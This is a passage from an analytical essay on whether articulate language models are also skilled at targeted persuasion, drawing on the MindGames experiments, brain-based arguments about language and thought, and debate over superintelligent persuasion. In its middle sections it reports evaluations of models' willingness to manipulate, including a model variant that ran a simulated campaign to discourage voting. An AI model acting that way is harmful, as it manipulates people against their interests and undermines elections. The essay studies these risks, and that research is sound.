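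Persuasive skill in models may thus be at least two skills. Ranking models by how much they change people's attitudes might not predict which would sell the most software, just as a manager's rating of a salesperson is a poor guide to that person's sales.

### Willingness to manipulate

Developers and outside researchers also test whether models will manipulate people. Some of these tests resemble the questionnaires on Machiavellianism, because they measure what a model tends to do rather than how well it does it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. This difference doesn't show that Gemini argues better, because developers can train a model to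 refuse without removing its ability to persuade.

*CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to score 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. Five of the models scored above 1,420 on Arena, a ranking based on which of two replies users prefer, and four of those five were also the four most manipulative. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest Arena score, suggesting that greater capability doesn't always come with more manipulation. Arena is also an odd measure of general capability here, because a model can raise its score by being good at pleasing people.

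Safety tests increasingly try to measure success as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, how much people's attitudes and behaviour change. Separate measures matter because a model that tries to manipulate more often may not be better at it, just as the people most willing to bluff were not the most skilled at bluffing.

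In September 2026 Anthropic published a result from a test in which Mythos 5.1 ran an influence campaign by itself. The result appears in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests. A summary of an earlier version of the test, *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, describes simulated social media with moderators and opponents, and a campaign to discourage people from voting. A variant of Mythos 5.1 trained to help with any request scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation.

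Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The test seemed saturated, with scores too near the top to distinguish strong models from one another. The targets were also simulated voters, who may give in to arguments that real voters would ignore. Running a campaign also takes planning and persistence, so a model could score well without being especially good at understanding people.

### Finding out what the other person knows

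Unlike these tests, MindGames (Moore et al., 2025) requires a model to discover what a particular listener wants. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target is a simple program with fixed preferences. It answers questions accurately but gives no information unless asked, and it picks the proposal that best fits its preferences given the facts it has.

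In one game about AI policy proposals, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target likes rapid development, and switches to A if told that A would speed up development and C would reduce safety. If the persuader also mentions that B would increase both speed and public trust, the target chooses B, so a persuader who reveals everything loses.

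Each game has nine facts. Two are needed to win, two others lose the game and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never revealing a losing fact. The part in brackets is the chance that both winning facts come up, given that no losing one has. With six facts, the formula gives .221 × .340, or about 7.5%, which is the best a random persuader can do. With twelve facts, the chance falls to about 3%.

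Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in two versions of a persuasion game. In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and in the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask. In the revealed version, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden version, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, which did not do reliably better than chance.

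The model revealed facts too soon, averaging 2.3 in its first message compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions. People won more often as the conversation went on, whereas the models did about as well with one message as with eight. Miriam made much the same mistake when she wrote three pages answering every objection before finding out which one mattered.

Moore and colleagues changed the game to test Bellack's distinction between lacking a social behaviour and not using it. A hint that the persuader might want to ask questions didn't help o1-preview win. After it saw an example of a successful game, its success rate in the hidden version rose from 20% to 60%. When the rules made it choose at each turn between asking and revealing, the rate reached 80%. These figures come from only 20 games each, but the gains are large. Apparently o1-preview could use the answers well but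 rarely asked for them on its own. By contrast, models without training in long reasoning didn't win more often even when they were led to ask more questions.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with o3, a stronger reasoning model from April 2025. They then replaced the program with people, who pretended to have assigned likes and dislikes in the second experiment and used their own in the third.

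| Target | Information about the target | Human persuaders' success | o3's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own views | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own views | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

In the hidden version of the game against the program, o3 comes closest to being articulate but poor at targeted persuasion. In one game, it opened with a polished argument that its proposal would speed up AI development and raise public trust, both of which the target disliked. It did not ask how the target felt about these outcomes until several messages later.

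With real people, the weakness almost disappeared from the results. When the information was hidden, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, although the differences were not statistically significant. It did so while asking fewer than one question per game on average.

People may have made questions unnecessary by saying what they cared about, but that can't be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen given the facts revealed to the role-playing targets. In the hidden version, o3's conversations and the human persuaders' would each have persuaded it only 2% of the time, so o3 and the humans must have succeeded largely by other means. Role-playing targets may have agreed with a persuader when two proposals suited them equally, and people with their own views may have changed their minds about what mattered.

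The figures for people with their own views are the least certain. The 94% is 17 of 18 games, and the 43% is 10 of 23. The researchers left out most of o3's games in that experiment because the person's first choice didn't match the preferences they had given in a survey. When the researchers put those games back, o3's advantage in the revealed version remained, but its advantage from having the information did not.

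The failure against the program could also have causes other than a poor grasp of minds. Moore and colleagues mention trouble planning several steps ahead and the strangeness of a partner who never volunteers anything. People did no better when they could see everything they needed to know, which suggests that the game also strains memory and calculation.

A failure by o3 also doesn't show that current models would fail. Slater and colleagues' results for GPT-5 show that a newer model can plan around other people's beliefs when it knows them, though o1-preview and o3 could do that too. The two older models didn't ask what those beliefs were, but a change of format was enough to make o1-preview ask. Developers could probably train a model to ask first.

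Most people in these experiments were discussing subjects such as lunar development with a stranger, so they had little reason to hide what they wanted, but Ruth did. The program didn't volunteer what mattered but disclosed it when asked. Ruth wouldn't have volunteered it either, and she might not have admitted it even if Miriam had asked. A model in Miriam's place would have had to guess it from how Ruth answered questions about something else.

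## Whether the human pattern should carry over to language models

When o3 opened with a polished argument before finding out what its target wanted, it made much the same mistake as Miriam did with Ruth. It is tempting to explain both failures in the same way, by saying that skill with words is one thing and skill with people another. The reasoning behind that explanation has three steps:

1. In people, verbal ability and social skill can come apart.
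2. They are therefore separate abilities.
3. A language model could therefore have one without the other.

In humans, social and persuasive skill is separate from verbal intelligence in a limited sense. Social intelligence and verbal knowledge correlate at about .38, and some strokes impair the understanding of sarcasm but spare vocabulary. But nearly all this evidence is about understanding people or getting on with them. Researchers have hardly measured how verbal ability relates to persuasion, so the evidence for separation is weakest for persuasion, the skill that matters most here.

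The third step depends on what "could" means. In one sense the conclusion is trivially true, because a developer can already train a model to write well and refuse to persuade anyone. The more interesting claim is that an articulate model may well be poor at persuading a particular person even when it doesn't refuse. The human evidence supports that claim only if models resemble people in whatever makes persuasive skill separate from verbal ability.

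### Why a weak correlation doesn't prove separate abilities

The second step goes wrong because a correlation across people describes how they differ from one another, not how any of them does the task.

Suppose the students in an art class draw faces and buildings. Both kinds of drawing use the same eye, hand and sense of proportion. The students are fairly similar in these abilities, but some have drawn hundreds of faces because they like people, while others have mostly drawn churches. If differences in these abilities account for 20% of the variation in the marks for each subject, and practice accounts for the rest, the two sets of marks will correlate at only .20, provided that practice at one subject is unrelated to practice at the other.

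A student who broke her wrist would lose both skills, but a psychologist who saw only the marks might conclude that drawing faces is a separate ability. If all the students had practised both subjects equally, the correlation between their marks would rise to nearly 1, because the students would differ only in eye and hand.

Anything that everyone has equally doesn't affect a correlation. Students in a drawing class all need a hand to draw, but if their hands were equally good, hands would explain none of the differences in their marks. Similarly, nearly everyone in studies of verbal and social ability can talk, remember and reason, and both kinds of task may depend heavily on these shared abilities.

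A high correlation, like the one between models' benchmark scores, doesn't show that the same parts do all the work either.

Whether the human pattern should carry over to models therefore depends on why people are often better at one skill than the other. If Miriam writes better than she handles colleagues because she has had much more practice at writing, a model with plenty of practice at both need not have the same gap.

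### Language and thought in brains and in models

Evidence from the brain is more relevant to the second step because it concerns how the abilities work. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) use this evidence to make the main published argument that draws conclusions about models from findings about people. They distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional linguistic competence (using language to do things in the world). Functional competence requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

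"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" argues that the brain's language network supports only formal competence, since it is distinct from the networks for other kinds of thought. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, may still be able to play chess and deal with complex social situations.

Mahowald and colleagues conclude that a model that writes fluently is not necessarily good at thinking. Learning to predict words teaches a model the rules and patterns of language (formal competence), but not necessarily how to use language in the world (functional competence). They suggest that a model that uses language as people do will need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, which developers could build in or which might emerge during training.

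This argument supports the three-step one less than it seems to. Formal competence is narrower than verbal ability, because it covers grammar and the correct use of words but not verbal reasoning. A model with only formal competence might write grammatical sentences that made little sense, and nobody would call it articulate and analytical. Mahowald and colleagues also take their examples of poor reasoning from GPT-3 and GPT-4. By 2025 developers had greatly improved models' reasoning through post-training, so the gap between formal competence and reasoning had depended partly on what developers chose to train.

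Mahowald and colleagues allow that a model trained on text could acquire functional competence. People put much of what they know about the world into words, so a model can learn it from text. They also point out that children who get access to language late develop social reasoning late, which suggests that language helps people learn about minds, even if adults use different brain regions for language and social reasoning.

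*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related objection to the evidence from patients. An injury may show that an adult uses different mechanisms for language and thought, but not that the two developed separately. This limit also applies to PH's case, because he had normal language before his injury. The objection matters for models because the question about them is which abilities develop during training.

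Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the same division inside five models. They found the circuit for each of five formal and five functional tasks. A circuit is a small part of the network that can still do the task when researchers disrupt the rest. If models were organised as Mahowald and colleagues describe the brain, the formal circuits would overlap a good deal with one another and little with the functional ones.

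The formal and functional circuits overlapped little, but circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little, so there was no sign of a single language network. A second test, in which Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to do another task, gave more support to the division between formal and functional. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

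The comparison with the brain is uncertain. Hanna and colleagues cite neuroscientists who think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all. Even if a model did have separate circuits for the two, that wouldn't predict a weakness in either, because both circuits could work well.

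### Do the human causes exist in a text model?

Some of the separation in people arises because social skill depends on recognising emotions in faces and voices, which is only weakly related to intelligence. Daniel relied on this ability when he noticed Ruth going quiet. A model that exchanges typed messages doesn't need it, so this cause of the separation doesn't apply, but the model also lacks the information that faces and voices provide. A model that spoke to people over video would need the ability and might be poor at it.

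Mental speed is another cause. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, William von Hippel and colleagues found that it mattered more than IQ for charisma. Quick thinkers may be able to consider more responses in the moment or hide an inappropriate reaction, but they were no better at handling conflict or interpreting feelings. In a typed conversation, the other person waits for the reply, so this cause hardly applies to a model.

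People's own feelings also affect how well they persuade. A salesperson may take offence or give up after a bad morning, whereas a model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't carry the last refusal into the next one. But feelings may also be useful. EVR could describe sensible behaviour but not choose it, and Damasio's explanation is that EVR had lost the bodily reactions that warn people off bad choices. If that is right, a text model, which has no such reactions either, might have the same trouble unless training supplies a substitute. This is speculative, but it is one cause of the human pattern that could also apply to models.

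Motivation carries over to language models in a different form. Even if an experimenter gives every model the same aim, post-training may have left a model with a habit of explaining when it should ask questions.

The last cause is limited practice. The more time Miriam spends on reports, the less she has for her colleagues, so her interests alone can make her skills uneven, as happened with the art students. Models have far more material to learn from. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training text would take 500,000 years to get through. (Their essay says 5 million years, apparently by mistake.) A model can therefore learn from both novels and legal reports, although reading about persuasion is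 different from practising it.

### Why models might be uneven anyway

When developers train a language model, they can reward some skills much more easily than others. A program can run code and check at once whether it works. Finding out whether a message changed someone's mind takes a willing person and several minutes, or months if the change has to last. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that training models on valuable tasks such as coding does little to give them the skills that bring people power. He has no measurements to support this, but it is plausible because coding is much easier to reward than persuasion.

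Long conversations make the problem worse. Barak and Edelman point out that if every action carries some risk of a dead end, successes become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of ruining an attempt at persuasion. The persuader then has a 43% chance of getting through eight messages, but only a 1.5% chance of getting through forty. A model rewarded only for final success would have very few successes to learn from.

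Trial and error is harder in conversation than in chess, because a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can restore a person's mood after a tactless remark. Developers can partly get around this. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model that scored each possible reply without waiting for the conversation to end. Developers can also let a model practise on simulated people, though it may then learn what persuades them rather than what persuades real people.

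A model may also lack information about the person it is trying to persuade. Daniel had worked with Ruth and could see how she reacted, whereas a model might have only her written objections. If it failed to guess her fear from those, a perceptive person might well have failed too. The failure would then be due to missing information rather than poor social skill, so a fair comparison has to give the model and the human the same information.

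The third reason is that describing people is different from influencing them. Someone who has read many novels about offices could predict that Ruth will resist without knowing what to say to her. Moore and colleagues distinguish associative theory of mind, which links cues to likely behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which treats behaviour as caused by beliefs and wishes that a persuader can change. They suggest that o3 relies on the associative kind.

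The questions o3 asked give this suggestion some support. When people were the target, o3 asked about their knowledge or wishes 2.2 times per game if it could already see the answers, but only 0.4 times if it couldn't. Against the computer program, though, it asked more when the answers were hidden (4.7 times, compared with 3.3). Trouble with planning could also explain its failures.

### Whether more intelligence makes a better persuader

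Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a very intelligent system to be very persuasive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" such a system might develop. Barak and Edelman doubt this, arguing that a large advantage in intelligence can be little help in persuading others, as anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows.

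One reply is that a person will get the bone from the dog more often than another dog would, by distracting it or offering it something better. Daniel did something similar when he offered Ruth a role in the changeover. The dog example also leaves out language, which people usually use to find out what someone wants.

Barak and Edelman claim that the returns to intelligence diminish, but diminishing returns can still be useful. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with models of different sizes fit both ideas, because each further point of attitude change took much more computation than the last, but the gains had not stopped.

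Barak and Edelman also cite evidence from human leaders. On Swedish army entrance tests, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 1.0 for economists. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

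That test is too strict. Suppose the heads of large companies are the most successful one in a thousand at business leadership. They would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in success. If intelligence correlated with success at *r*, their average intelligence would be 3.4 × *r* standard deviations above the mean, so an average of 0.85 implies a correlation of about .25. That is close to the .23 that Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal found between mental ability and sales performance. An average of three standard deviations would require a correlation of nearly .90, and other factors could then explain little of the variation in success.

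Leadership is also a poor measure of persuasive skill. Patel argues that powerful people get much of their power from authority and trust, which lead many people to cooperate with them. A forum post, *intelligence as privilege escalation*, suggests that voters may avoid a clever schemer because they can't tell whose interests they will serve. Very intelligent candidates could then lose elections even if they argued better than their opponents. A model might face the same distrust. Ruth could believe Daniel's offer because she knew him, but might not believe the same words from a chatbot.

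*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, answers the argument about leaders differently. It argues that charisma is as much a product of the brain as engineering skill is, and that the relevant comparison is between humans and mice. As with hands in the art class, everyone has the kind of brain that makes charisma possible, so differences between people can't show how much that brain contributes.

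But this answer uses a definition of intelligence that already includes charisma. Under that definition, a system with every human mental ability would be charismatic, but a system trained mostly on code and mathematics might not become so. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills. A reader of his essay replied that a model trained on the right data could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense. Both sides think such a model is possible but disagree about whether current training is likely to produce one.

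Evolution gives another reason to expect slower progress in persuasion. A commenter on the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that persuading others has long helped people have children, while mathematics has not. If so, people should already be much closer to the limit of skill in persuasion than in mathematics, and AI should overtake them in mathematics first. The commenter has doubts about this because models are already fairly persuasive. However, some of the models' lead over people comes from how much they can say, since an AI limited to human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters.

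The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the narrower prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes and disputes this prediction. It cites a study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when given personal information about them, as well as cases in which people harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

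Neither kind of evidence settles the question. Someone can change their mind in a debate without giving anything up, and even the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment cost people at most £1 and went to a charity that many would gladly support. Ruth, by contrast, thought she might lose her job if she agreed. The individual cases are serious, but they don't show whether a trained person would have had more influence.

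### What each view predicts

These views lead to different predictions about a model that is weak at targeted persuasion:

| Explanation for the weakness | Tasks the model should fail | Tasks it should still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Too little general competence | Long planning tasks of every kind, including those without people | Short, familiar writing tasks |
| A separate social ability that training has not developed | Working out what Ruth fears, even with full notes of what she said and did | Equally complicated problems about machines or accounts |
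| Missing information, or a habit of not asking for it | Persuading someone whose wishes it can't see | The same task when it can see the wishes or has to ask about them |
| Learning about people only as an observer | Choosing what to say over many turns | Questions about what a character thinks, or why someone else's conversation failed |
| Little benefit from further intelligence | Persuading people whom skilled humans also fail to persuade | Most persuasion that skilled humans manage |

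The first two explanations also lead to different predictions about later models. If the problem is a lack of general competence, it should fade as models improve at other things, even without training in persuasion. If the problem is an undeveloped social ability, a model could become much better at coding and still misjudge Ruth.

The MindGames results fit the third explanation best. Both o1-preview and o3 did well when they could see what the target knew and wanted, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason about people. In a small test, o1-preview also succeeded much more often when the rules made it choose between asking and revealing. But the fourth explanation fits nearly as well, because a model that can see the target's wishes only has to match facts to them, and rules that make it consider asking leave it less to plan.

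Researchers could learn more from a version of the game without a person. The model might have to work out which of a machine's settings matter and change them to produce a certain result. If the machine required as many steps and as much memory as the human target, a model that failed at both would probably have trouble with planning, while one that succeeded only with the machine would have a social weakness.

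The last explanation would need a different test because it predicts a limit on how persuasive models can be, rather than a particular kind of mistake. Researchers would have to find people with something to lose, as Ruth believed she had, and test whether each new generation of models persuaded more of them than the one before.
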